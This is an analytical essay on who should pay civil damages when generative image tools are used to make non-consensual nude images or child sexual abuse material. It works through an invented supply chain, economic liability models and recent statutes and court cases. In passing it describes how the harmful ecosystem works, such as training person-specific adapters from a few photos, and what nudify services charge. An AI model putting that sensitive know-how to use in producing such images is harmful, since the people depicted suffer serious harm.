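# Strict liability, negligence and intent: who should pay for harm done with generative image tools

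## How a harmful image is made, and what each liability standard asks

Generative image tools can turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude or sexual picture. When someone does this without consent, the harm to the person shown can be severe. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) describes victims, often adolescents, who suffer lasting anxiety and distress and sometimes become suicidal. Civil liability law decides who has to compensate them. The maker of the picture is the obvious defendant, but other people trained the model, adapted it, sold access to it and distributed the picture. Courts and legislators are still working out which of them should pay, and under what conditions.

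The debate is mostly about three liability standards. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under intent-based liability, it pays only if it had a guilty state of mind.

### The images and the tools

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a sexual or nude image of a real, identifiable adult that somebody made or shared without that adult's consent, whether it came from a camera or a generator. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) shows the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a person under eighteen, and consent never makes it lawful. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, point out that some definitions of CSAM don't require a real child, while NCII always requires a real, identifiable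 person. That difference matters more in a prosecution than in a civil claim, which a victim has to bring.

An image model is the trained file that turns a text prompt or a photograph into a new picture. A hosted generator is a model that runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can see and refuse requests. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and Flux, from Black Forest Labs, are two popular families of open-weight models.

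An adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small add-on file that specialises a base model in a subject, style or person. Training one takes little computing power because it leaves the base model's own parameters unchanged and adjusts only a few small matrices added to its layers. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that some adapter makers had used as few as 20 photographs of their subject. They also found a tutorial that promised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Some adapters let a model generate one person's face, while others let it generate a type of content, such as nudity, from a photograph of anybody.

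Nobody can count the images that people make this way, since much of the work happens on private computers, but the tools are easier to count. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research charity, lists 181 websites that produce sexualised images from uploaded photos of real people. ISD's researchers found the sites through search engines and links in social media posts, and checked each by hand. Based on estimates from the analytics firm SimilarWeb, the sites together drew an average of about 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. This total is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because SimilarWeb models its figures instead of observing visits directly, it had no data for 21 of the sites, and a person who used two sites was probably counted twice.

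The largest count of adapters that copy a particular person comes from Civitai, a site where users share models and adapters. In data that ran to December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", 80% of which were LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded the 34,439 models about 14.9 million times in total. The team worked from tags and descriptions and generated no images, so the count includes any likeness models that people use innocently. But 14.5% of the celebrity models were also tagged "sexy", and in a separate set of 2,083 deepfake models that the team labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

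A newer count looks far lower. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight repositories up to 31 May 2026 and found 23,947 models whose descriptions advertised some harmful use, of which only 935 offered likenesses of real people. The two counts used different methods, so the lower figure does not show that supply collapsed. The earlier team took everything under one tag, whereas Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and kept only models that openly declared their purpose. They also counted versions and copies separately. Between the two counts, in April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive, an archive site that publishes no content policy.

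The victims are also increasingly people who are not celebrities. Mai and colleagues cite a study by Cui, Wu and Zhang of nudification on the forum 4chan, in which such people made up 55.8% of targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

### One image, from the model to the school

In an invented case, a company trains an image model and publishes the weights under a licence that forbids sexual images of real people. It also sells access to a hosted version with filters. A pseudonymous user trains an adapter that makes the model good at replacing clothes with bare skin, and uploads it to a model repository. An app operator downloads both files, runs them together on a rented server and sells "undressing" at a dollar a picture. A boy uploads a photograph of a fifteen-year-old classmate, copied from her Instagram account, to the app. He posts the result on a social network, and half the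 school sees it before anyone reports it. The picture is CSAM because she is fifteen; if she were eighteen, it would be NCII.

The company knew, as did anyone who had followed earlier open releases, that some people would use its model this way. It did not know about the adapter, the app or the girl. It chose the training data and the safeguards and decided to release the weights, but after that it had little control. Mai and colleagues note that a developer can collect contact details and make users accept a policy before they download a model, but cannot enforce that policy afterwards. If the boy had used the hosted version, the company would have received both the photograph and the request, and could have refused. The company earned nothing from this picture, because its money comes from the hosted version and from business licences.

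The stranger who uploaded the adapter knew what it was for but not who would use it, and could delete the upload but not recall the copies. Uploaders usually make little money from this. By Hawkins and colleagues' figures, tips on all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents a model. Commissions are another source of income. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 "bounties", paid requests that Civitai users posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and confirmed 323 that sought depictions of real people. A repository like Civitai sells the virtual currency used in these payments and can delete files. It also holds the tags, descriptions and requests, so it may know much more about a given adapter than the company behind the base model does.

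The app's operator was in the strongest position on every count. It picked the two files, combined them, wrote the advertising and received every photograph. ISD found that such services typically charge 10 to 50 cents a generation, or $9.99 to $19.99 a month for a subscription, and that card payments often pass through cryptocurrency intermediaries. An operator can also refuse jobs. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swap services in which 70% complied with requests to put a face on a nude image, and the other 30% had some guardrail that led to a refusal.

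The boy knew the girl, knew her age and knew she had not agreed. He chose the photograph and chose to post the result, and he made no money. The social network did not know about the picture until it was first reported, though it may well have known that similar pictures were circulating. It controlled how far the image spread and how long it stayed up, and it sold advertising around it. In the United States, a statute called Section 230 blocks many claims against the network because it bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post.

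Real supply chains have more links than this. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sort the technologies involved into 11 categories, including search engines, app stores and payment processors. They add that several American states have made it a crime to create such images but have not clearly defined who in the chain counts as the "creator".

### Why suing the user often fails

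In principle, the girl has a good claim against the boy. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues list defamation, false light (a privacy tort against harmful and misleading public depictions) and intentional infliction of emotional distress. In practice, they argue, such suits rarely help, because most users are hard to identify, out of reach or judgment-proof (unable to pay an award). Teenagers are the standard example. A pending suit in Pennsylvania suggests that identifying the user is not enough. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that the plaintiffs allege male students at a private school made hundreds of explicit images of at least 59 girls. According to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), an account of the latest complaint, the families know who the two boys are, and the complaint states that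 both pleaded guilty to felony charges in March 2026. The families have nonetheless sued the school, for an alleged failure to act on a tip in 2023, and ten unnamed AI companies. Their decision to sue more widely is understandable, since two minors are unlikely to be able to compensate 59 people. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### What the girl would have to prove

Intent has grades, and which grade the law requires can decide a case. People act with purpose when they aim to cause the harm, and with knowledge when they are practically certain it will follow, whether or not they want it. Recklessness, a lower grade, means seeing a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway.

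The boy very likely acted with purpose, or at least knowledge. The app's operator might say, perhaps truthfully, that it only wanted money. But ISD found similar sites that advertise undressing "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends", and a court could find that an operator who advertises this way knows its customers upload pictures of other people. Recklessness is probably the most that anyone could show against the company that released the base model, and only with evidence that people inside it saw how serious the risk was.

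The wording of a statute therefore matters. Mai and colleagues contrast a 2025 Texas law, which covers AI systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, with a Tennessee law that covers anyone who knowingly produces or distributes tools designed for that purpose. Under the Texas law, a developer whose model also draws landscapes can easily argue that producing CSAM was not its sole intent.

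A company can be negligent without a guilty state of mind. Even if it never considered nudification, and so could not have been reckless about it, it can be negligent if a reasonable company in its place would have foreseen the misuse and guarded against it. The girl would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. How much care is reasonable depends partly on what the precautions cost.

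Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable however careful they were. In American law the most likely route to it is product liability, which requires that the product had a defect. For a design defect, courts commonly apply a risk-utility test, under which a product is defective if it lacked a safety measure that was worth its cost. Product liability falls on commercial sellers, so it fits the company and the app much better than a hobbyist with a username or a boy at school. The last column of the table applies strict liability to everyone in the chain, as if a legislature or court had extended it that far.

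| Party | Intent | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model company | Did it want such images, know they would follow, or disregard a serious risk that it saw? | Were its safeguards reasonable when it released the weights? | Did its model, with any defect the law requires, help to cause this image? |
| Adapter's author | Did the author make the file in order to undress real people, or know that users would? | Would a careful person have published it? | Did the app run this adapter for this image? |
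| App operator | Did it know that customers uploaded other people's photographs? | Did it check age, consent or content before it generated anything? | Did its service produce this image? |
| Classmate | Did he know that she had not agreed, and mean to humiliate her? | Should he have foreseen the harm? | Did his upload and his post cause it? |
| Model repository | Did it know what the adapter was for and keep it available? | Did it screen uploads and act on complaints with reasonable care? | Did the operator get the adapter from it? |
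| Social network | Did it know of the picture and leave it up? | Did it deal with reports reasonably fast? | Did its distribution add to the harm? |

Every entry in the last column concerns causation, which the girl must prove even under strict liability. She has to show that the defendant's product or conduct contributed to her injury, and that the link is close enough to count in law. Defendants will dispute the closeness of the link wherever a third person's crime stands in between. Courts do not generally excuse a party whose act did the damage because someone else stood ready to do the same, which weakens any argument by the company that the app would otherwise have used a rival's model.

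The evidence is the harder problem. Mai and colleagues observe that people who share these pictures rarely disclose how they made them. Research is divided on whether a watermark (a faint signal that some developers build into their models' output) survives fine-tuning. Evidence is even harder to find when models are combined. A general model for filling in part of a picture and an adapter trained on one person may each be harmless alone, and no one yet has a reliable way to measure how much each contributed to what they produce together. The girl in the invented case could at least start from the app, if the boy admits which one he used. The Pennsylvania families, whose complaint alleges about 350 images, have so far had to sue defendants named only by a placeholder, "John Doe AI Companies 1-10".

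## How each standard changes what a developer does

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Economists have modelled this effect in detail, mostly with cars and factories in mind. They usually consider a rule best if it leads people to make choices that maximize the benefits of an activity minus both the harm it causes and the cost of preventing harm. Damages don't change this total, since one side receives what the other pays.

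### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's (1947) opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because her attendant had left 21 hours before she broke loose. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for the attendant's absence. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours in daylight,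 so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

To see what the formula requires of a developer, suppose a company has built a general image tool. Releasing it would earn the company $4 million and give the public another $9 million in benefits that nobody pays the company for. Without safeguards, the expected harm from people abusing the tool would be $10 million, which is P times L added up over everyone the tool might injure. Moderate safeguards would cost $2 million and cut the expected harm to $3 million. Heavy safeguards would cost $6 million and cut it to $2 million.

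The moderate safeguards cost 2 and prevent 7 of harm, so under the formula the company must adopt them. The heavy safeguards cost 6 and prevent 8, which is 4 more in cost than the moderate ones for only 1 more in prevented harm. Reasonable care therefore means the moderate safeguards. A court that compared the heavy safeguards only with having none would wrongly require them, because they prevent more harm than they cost.

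### The general tool under three rules

The table shows the company's profit under each liability standard, and the value of each choice to society, including the company. The figures are for a case where victims can trace all the harm to the tool, the company can pay, and courts value the harm correctly.

| Company's choice | Harm | Profit, intent rule | Profit, negligence | Profit, strict liability | Value to society |
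|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without safeguards | 10 | 4 | −6 | −6 | 3 |
| Release with moderate safeguards | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 8 |
| Release with heavy safeguards | 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 5 |

Under negligence, the company releases the tool with moderate safeguards and makes 2. It owes nothing for the remaining 3 of harm because it took reasonable care. Without safeguards, it would lose 6 if a court held it liable for all the harm, or 3 if the court held it liable only for the 7 of harm that moderate safeguards would have prevented. It would choose to install them in either case.

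Strict liability also makes the moderate safeguards the cheapest choice. Precautions and damages together cost the company 5 with the moderate safeguards, 8 with the heavy ones and 10 with none. But the tool earns only 4, so the company withdraws it rather than lose 1, and society loses a release worth 8.

Under an intent rule that requires purpose, the company owes nothing, because it doesn't want anyone to abuse the tool. Safeguards would only cost it money, so it releases the tool without them and makes 4. If the rule also covered recklessness, a company whose own staff had predicted the abuse could be liable, and it would then behave much as it does under negligence. But that rule would also give the company a reason not to ask its staff for predictions.

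### How carefully, and whether at all

In this example, the company should take the same care in releasing the tool under negligence as under strict liability, but whether it releases the tool at all depends on which rule applies. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, bases its comparison of the two rules on this distinction between care and activity level. Care is how carefully someone does something, and activity level is how much of it they do, including whether they do it at all.

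His main example is driving. Under negligence, drivers who always take due care never pay for the pedestrians they hit, so they have no reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to go out. They may drive on a whim even though every trip puts someone at risk. Under strict liability, they would pay for each accident, so they would make only the trips worth more to them than the harm they expected to cause.

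In the model, let x be the level of care and y the level of activity. Let a(x, y) be the value of the activity to the injurer after the cost of care, and let l(x) be the expected harm from each unit of activity. Society is best off when a(x, y) − y·l(x) is as large as possible. Under strict liability the injurer pays y·l(x), so its profit is this same expression and it chooses the levels of care and activity that are best for society. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care pays nothing for the harm. It therefore considers only a(x, y) and expands its activity beyond the level that is best for society, until more activity brings it no further benefit.

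When a business injures strangers, the liability standard affects behavior through prices. Under negligence, a careful taxi firm's fares don't include the cost of injuries to pedestrians, so rides are too cheap and people take too many. Strict liability adds the expected cost of those injuries to the fare. Shavell concluded that for harm to strangers who can't affect the risk, strict liability is efficient and negligence is second best. The people in non-consensual images are strangers in this sense because they have no dealings with the developer and can't bargain with it.

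The case for strict liability is weaker if victims can also reduce the risk, because no liability rule can then make both sides bear the whole loss. Strict liability is still the better choice if restraining injurers matters more than restraining victims. Shavell thought this might explain why the law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities and to keeping wild animals. Those activities are distinctive and carry a real risk, while the victims are typically going about their lives. Running a nudification service fits this description well, since having a photograph online is an ordinary part of life. A general image tool fits it less well, because most of its uses are harmless.

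In principle, courts could fix the weakness of negligence by counting the level of activity as part of due care. According to Shavell, they usually don't because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and they rarely know enough to do that. He expected them to make an exception where the right level is easy to see.

The same problem applies to anything else the standard of care leaves out, such as Shavell's example of safety research. Suppose the company could develop a filter that reduced the remaining harm from 3 to 1. Under negligence it already owes nothing for that harm, so the research would save it no money. Under strict liability the filter would save it 2 in damages, turning the loss of 1 into a profit if development cost less than 1.

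### Benefits the company cannot collect

Strict liability is efficient in the model but removes a valuable tool in the example because the company receives none of the 9 of public benefit. In Shavell's formula, all the benefits of an activity go to the injurer or to customers who pay for it. If customers value a product at more than its production cost plus the harm it does, they will pay a price that covers both, and the product stays on the market. In the example, most of the people who benefit pay nothing, so the company has 4 of income against 5 of cost, even though the total benefit to society is 13.

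This is the main economic reason not to apply strict liability to general tools, and it's strongest for developers who give their models away. It doesn't depend on an exact figure for the public benefit, because with the numbers above, withdrawal is a mistake whenever that benefit is greater than 1. The company would also stay in the market under strict liability if it could charge for a little more than 1 of the 9.

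The argument relies on benefits the developer does not collect, which nobody can observe directly and which developers have an obvious interest in overstating. Negligence also keeps the tool available by leaving 3 of harm with the victims, who in effect subsidise everybody else's use of it. Shavell deliberately left fairness between the parties out of his analysis, but a legislature can consider it. The legislature could keep strict liability and pay the company a subsidy of slightly more than 1, or keep negligence and compensate victims from a public fund. Either way, the tool would remain available with moderate safeguards, and victims would be compensated.

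### A service with no wider benefit

Now suppose a nudification service earns 6, has no wider benefit and causes 20 in harm. Spending 1 on a precaution, such as refusing photographs of people who look very young, would reduce the harm to 15. Society is better off without the service in either case, by 14 if it takes no precaution and by 10 if it does.

Negligence handles this badly if the court looks only at precautions. Spending 1 prevents 5 of harm, so reasonable care requires it. Once the operator has spent that 1, it owes nothing, makes 5 and continues to do 15 of harm. The result would change if the court held that no reasonable person would run such a service at all. That ruling would concern the activity level, and this may be one of the exceptions Shavell had in mind, because there is no legitimate benefit for the court to weigh.

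Under strict liability, the operator would close the service even without such a ruling, because it would lose 14 without the precaution and 10 with it. An intent rule could also close the service if victims could prove the operator knew what its customers were doing.

Strict liability therefore leads to the wrong result for the general tool and the right one for the nudification service, while ordinary negligence does the opposite. This is because the two have different benefit figures. Negligence controls only how much care a developer takes, which does little damage when the activity is worth having but leaves most of the problem unsolved when it isn't worth having at all.

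### When the defendant cannot pay

These results assume that the operator pays what it owes. Many nudification services are anonymous or keep their money where a court can't reach it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models defendants whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Such defendants therefore take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. Under strict liability, a defendant with few enough assets takes no care at all.

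Suppose victims can collect only 2 from the nudification service, whatever the court awards.

| Operator's choice | Harm | Profit, strict liability, full payment | Profit, strict liability, only 2 collectible | Profit, negligence, only 2 collectible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operate without the precaution | 20 | −14 | 4 | 4 |
| Operate with the precaution | 15 | −10 | 3 | 5 |

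Strict liability no longer closes the service. The operator loses 2 whether or not it takes the precaution, so it skips the precaution, which costs 1, and does the full 20 of harm. Negligence now does slightly better. The operator spends 1 on the precaution to avoid losing 2 in liability, and harm falls to 15. Shavell found that negligence generally gives a poor defendant a stronger incentive to take care, because due care ends its liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. If victims could collect less than 1, neither rule would affect care.

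MacMinn (2002) points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that Shavell's model assumes care costs the defendant effort, not money. The example in effect makes the same assumption, because the precaution doesn't reduce the 2 that victims can collect. If the operator paid for the precaution out of that 2, victims could collect only 1. The precaution would then cost the operator nothing overall, and the operator would no longer have a reason to refuse it under strict liability.

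Shavell considered several remedies, all with drawbacks. A law could require the operator to insure itself for the full harm, but the premium would be at least 15, so the service would close. Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and adjusts the premium. If it can't, the customer has no reason to take care, and the requirement may make things worse. A law could also bar anyone without a minimum level of assets from operating a service. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that this can shut out people with few assets whose activity is worthwhile. A small research group with a useful model would be an obvious example.

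Another option is to extend liability to others who have money and some control over the defendant. The usual examples are employers and parent companies, but the reasoning could also apply to a firm that hosts a nudification service or processes its payments. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets to lose in a civil suit, though prisons are expensive. Direct regulation avoids the problem of defendants who can't pay because it acts before the harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists inability to pay as one of four factors in the choice between liability and regulation. The others are the chance that the party responsible will never be sued, whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, and administrative costs.

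### When most of the harm is never traced

The chance of never being sued matters even for a company with plenty of money. If victims can trace only one in ten of the general tool's harms to it, a company that releases the tool without safeguards expects to pay 1 instead of 10, and makes 3. (How far anyone can trace an image to a particular model is a technical question.) With moderate safeguards, the company makes 2 under negligence and 1.7 under strict liability. It therefore makes more without safeguards under both standards, and society gets 3 instead of 8.

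In theory, if a defendant pays for only one harm in ten, a court can multiply the damages by ten so that the company again expects to pay for all the harm it does. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. With damages multiplied by ten, the company takes care again under both standards, but its decisions differ again too, since it releases the tool with moderate safeguards under negligence and withdraws it under strict liability.

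A smaller multiplier would work better under strict liability in this example. If courts multiplied damages by five, the company would expect to pay for half the harm. It would make 0.5 with moderate safeguards and lose 1 without any, so it would release the tool with the safeguards. But a court would need a lot of information to find that figure. Under negligence, the multiplier can be less precise, because a careful company pays nothing however large it is. Multiplying by twenty would cause no problems as long as the court could tell careful companies from careless ones.

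American law limits this remedy. According to Calandrillo (2010), the Supreme Court treats about ten times compensatory damages as a constitutional ceiling on punitive damages, a limit he thinks makes no economic sense. With compensation added, the total can reach about eleven times the victim's loss, which is enough if one harm in ten comes to light. If only one in a hundred does, a company without safeguards would expect to pay 1.1, less than the 2 that the safeguards cost. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for egregious behaviour. Calandrillo would drop that requirement because a defendant can be hard to catch without having behaved especially badly.

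Multiplying damages doesn't deter defendants who can't pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan pointed out that earlier writers had treated disappearing and insolvent defendants as the same problem, and proposed to separate them. The example supports this distinction. Multiplying damages by ten makes a solvent company install safeguards, but if victims can collect only 2 from the nudification service, it makes no difference whether the court awards 20 or 200.

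### Whether courts can measure any of this

Courts don't have a table of harms and benefits. Hand (1949) made this point about his own formula in *Moisan v. Loftus et al*, two years after the barge case. A passenger had sued the driver of a truck that skidded on ice, and the court had to decide whether the driver was grossly negligent. Hand wrote that the cost of care was the only factor anyone could ever estimate in numbers, and often not even that. He said that there were never statistics on the probability of injury, and that nobody could estimate its size even roughly. He called attempts to apply the formula "illusory" and said they were useful at most for showing which factor decides a case.

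Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that the formula doesn't describe what courts do. He found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and never used it to settle whether someone was negligent. From 1947 to July 2002, federal appeals courts cited the barge case 57 times. Twenty-five of those citations came from the court of Richard Posner, the judge and economist who did most to promote the formula, and Posner or one like-minded colleague wrote almost all of them. Wright also objects to the formula on moral grounds, because it adds everyone's gains and losses together regardless of who benefits and who bears the risk. Most people think that matters, and that nobody may expose others to a serious risk they haven't accepted just because the gain is larger than the expected loss.

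The moral objection is strong here because the women and girls in these images get little or nothing from the tools that produce them. This is a reason to compensate them even when a developer took reasonable care. But it doesn't determine which safeguards the developer should have used. To decide that, a court has to compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it prevents, even if it doesn't put numbers on either.

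A court often needs only a rough comparison, so the practical objection is weaker than it looks. The moderate safeguards cost 2 and prevent 7 of harm, so a court could underestimate that harm by a factor of three and still require them. The nudification service would also close under strict liability even if courts awarded only a little more than a third of the true harm. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell argue that when harm is much larger than the injurer's gain, a modest error in estimating the harm won't tempt the injurer to go ahead, but a similar error in estimating the gain might if the law based damages on gain instead. This favours basing awards on what the victim suffered rather than on the dollar the operator charged for the picture.

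Errors that always go in the same direction are harder to answer. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run*, Posner applied the Hand formula to a hotel where an intruder had entered through an unlocked door and assaulted a guest, and declined to hold the hotel negligent. Brenner Johnson (2020) rewrote the case with a dissent arguing that courts often undervalue and misunderstand the loss in sexual violence. Courts seem liable to make the same mistake with non-consensual images, because the injury leaves no medical bill and some people will say that the picture isn't real. If a court counted only a quarter of the harm, it would value the harm that the moderate safeguards prevent at 1.75 instead of 7, and conclude that safeguards costing 2 were not required. Strict liability would have the same problem, because the nudification service would make a profit again if awards were a quarter of the true harm.

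Some writers conclude that courts should give up the balancing altogether. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the argument of the economist Mario Rizzo, who held that no objective measure of social cost exists and that strict liability is better because courts don't have to look for one. This is only partly convincing, because a court that applies strict liability still has to put a value on the injury, even though it doesn't have to judge the precautions. For general tools, the outcome is sensitive to that value. The company in the example releases its tool if awards come to less than two thirds of the true harm, and withdraws it if they come to more.

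In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) offered a more modest alternative to the Hand formula. Under their test, the court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", pays for the harm and can work out for itself which precautions are worth taking. They thought this test was better because a court can identify the right party more easily than it can work out the right precautions.

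The test gives a clear answer for a nudification service, since the operator sees every photograph and can refuse every job. The girl whose classmate copied her picture from Instagram could have avoided the harm only by staying off the internet. The test is less reliable for a general tool. The company may well be the cheapest cost avoider for some kinds of abuse, but its own calculation will leave out the 9 that goes to the public.

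## Nudification services: proving intent or banning the function

In the economic model, a nudification service is a good candidate for strict liability because it does serious harm and offers no legitimate benefit. Most of the new laws on such tools stop short of strict liability. In the UK, Texas, Tennessee and California, liability depends to varying degrees on what the people behind the tool intended, knew or appeared to intend. Minnesota banned the function itself in 2026, so an operator is liable for a nudified image regardless of intent.

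### Laws that depend on purpose or knowledge

The Texas statute is the hardest to satisfy because it requires "sole intent". Mai and colleagues read it as covering NCII as well as CSAM. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so victims cannot sue under it. Tennessee's criminal law requires knowledge but not a sole purpose, and it applies only to CSAM.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of intimate images of adults. The offence has been in force in England and Wales since 29 June 2026 and carries a prison sentence of up to three years. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the definition could cover a model adapter as well as an app. A director who consents to or connives in a company's offence is also guilty.

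Mai and colleagues describe the English approach as intent-based, but that label fits this offence poorly. A person supplies something "for use" as a generator if a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think so, so the prosecutor doesn't have to show what the defendant was thinking. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. This is close to negligence, except that the defendant has to prove that it took care. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026), explaining the clause to a fellow peer, called it a ban on nudification tools, which slightly overstates it.

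The same Act has a separate offence for CSAM tools, with a maximum sentence of five years, which the government had not yet brought into force in July 2026. It covers possession as well as supply. People who only possessed or supplied the tool can plead that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was, but those who made or adapted it don't have that defence. Neither offence gives the person in the picture a claim for damages.

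California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, does give victims a civil claim, including against people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly assist the making or sharing of sexual deepfakes. If a company that provides hosting or payments to a deepfake pornography service receives evidence of what the service does and doesn't stop providing them within 30 days, the law presumes that it is helping unlawfully. A victim can then rely on the date the company received the evidence instead of having to prove its state of mind. Victims who can't prove their losses can claim statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

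The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that the US Senate passed without opposition in January 2026 and sent to the House, would create a similar claim in federal court. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The bill would apply to people who knowingly make, share or solicit such images, and who knew or recklessly ignored that the person shown had not consented. It would cover a nudification service only if a court decided that the service, and not just its customer, had produced the image.

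### How to prove what an operator wanted

Courts usually have to infer intent from conduct, and advertising is often the best evidence. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted a slogan that nudification apps have used on mainstream social media, "Undress Any Girl You Want".

The features of a service can also be evidence of intent. A tool that accepts a stranger's holiday photo, offers a menu of sexual poses and never asks about consent has few innocent explanations. The memorandum cites a study in which fewer than half of nudification apps asked users whether the person pictured had agreed. Asking is a weak safeguard because users can lie, but it gives the operator some evidence that it believed its customers.

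Payment records show what customers were buying. The Supreme Court relied on this kind of evidence in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), when it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could use. If 90% of an app's income comes from one undressing tool, a court can draw a similar conclusion. Disguised payments are more ambiguous. They suggest the operator expected card companies to refuse its business, but not necessarily that it knew the people in the photographs had not consented.

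This evidence is much weaker when an operator hides the function in an ordinary photo app. Suppose the operator from the invented case relaunches its app as a photo editor. The store listing offers background removal, retouching and "outfit changes", with sample pictures of coats and dresses. Customers learn in a private chat group that the outfit tool will also remove clothes without replacing them. The Texas law hardly applies to this operator, because most of the app's features have nothing to do with nudity.

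If the law requires knowledge, the girl would need the operator's usage logs and its messages to the people who promote the app. In an American civil case, she would normally get these through discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. But discovery usually comes after the court has decided whether to dismiss the case, and to avoid dismissal she must allege facts that make guilty knowledge plausible. The operator can also keep no logs and leave the promotion to others, so that there is little to discover. The English test works better because a reasonable person who looks at "all the circumstances" can take the chat group into account, though somebody still has to find it.

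### What the Supreme Court requires of a helper

An operator that runs the model on its own server arguably makes the picture itself, in which case there is no need to show that it helped someone else make it. But the operator may reply that the customer made the picture and it only supplied the tool, and companies further up the supply chain will certainly say this. The US Supreme Court has considered that defence in several cases about other kinds of harm and has mostly accepted it.

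*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) is the most useful of these for victims. Two companies gave away file-sharing software that people used mainly to copy music and films illegally. An older ruling on video recorders protected sellers of products with substantial lawful uses, but the Court held that a distributor who promotes the unlawful use is liable for what users then do. The evidence showed that the companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy, and had built no filter. Their advertising income also rose with the amount of copying. The Court added that the missing filter would not have been enough by itself to make the companies liable.

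In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for knowingly letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. A helper is liable only if it takes part in the wrong consciously and culpably, and a company doesn't do that by offering everyone the same service and failing to remove some bad users. The Court left room for liability when a supplier provides unusually dangerous goods to a customer it knows to be bad.

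Mexico lost for similar reasons in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). It alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and designed some guns to appeal to cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most such suits, but not when they help someone else break the law. The Court held unanimously that Mexico had alleged only that the gun makers were indifferent to the traffickers, not that they wanted to help them succeed. It noted that the guns said to appeal to cartels also appealed to many lawful buyers.

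The Supreme Court went further in *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), holding that a provider is liable for its users' copying only if it intended them to infringe. The Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider that a jury had ordered to pay record companies $1 billion because it kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. Plaintiffs can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, which means the service has no substantial lawful use.

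An app that advertises undressing would probably fail both parts of the *Cox* test, while a general image model would pass both, even if its developer received reports of abuse every day. The disguised photo editor would quite possibly pass too, because background removal is a lawful use and its public advertising encourages nothing wrong.

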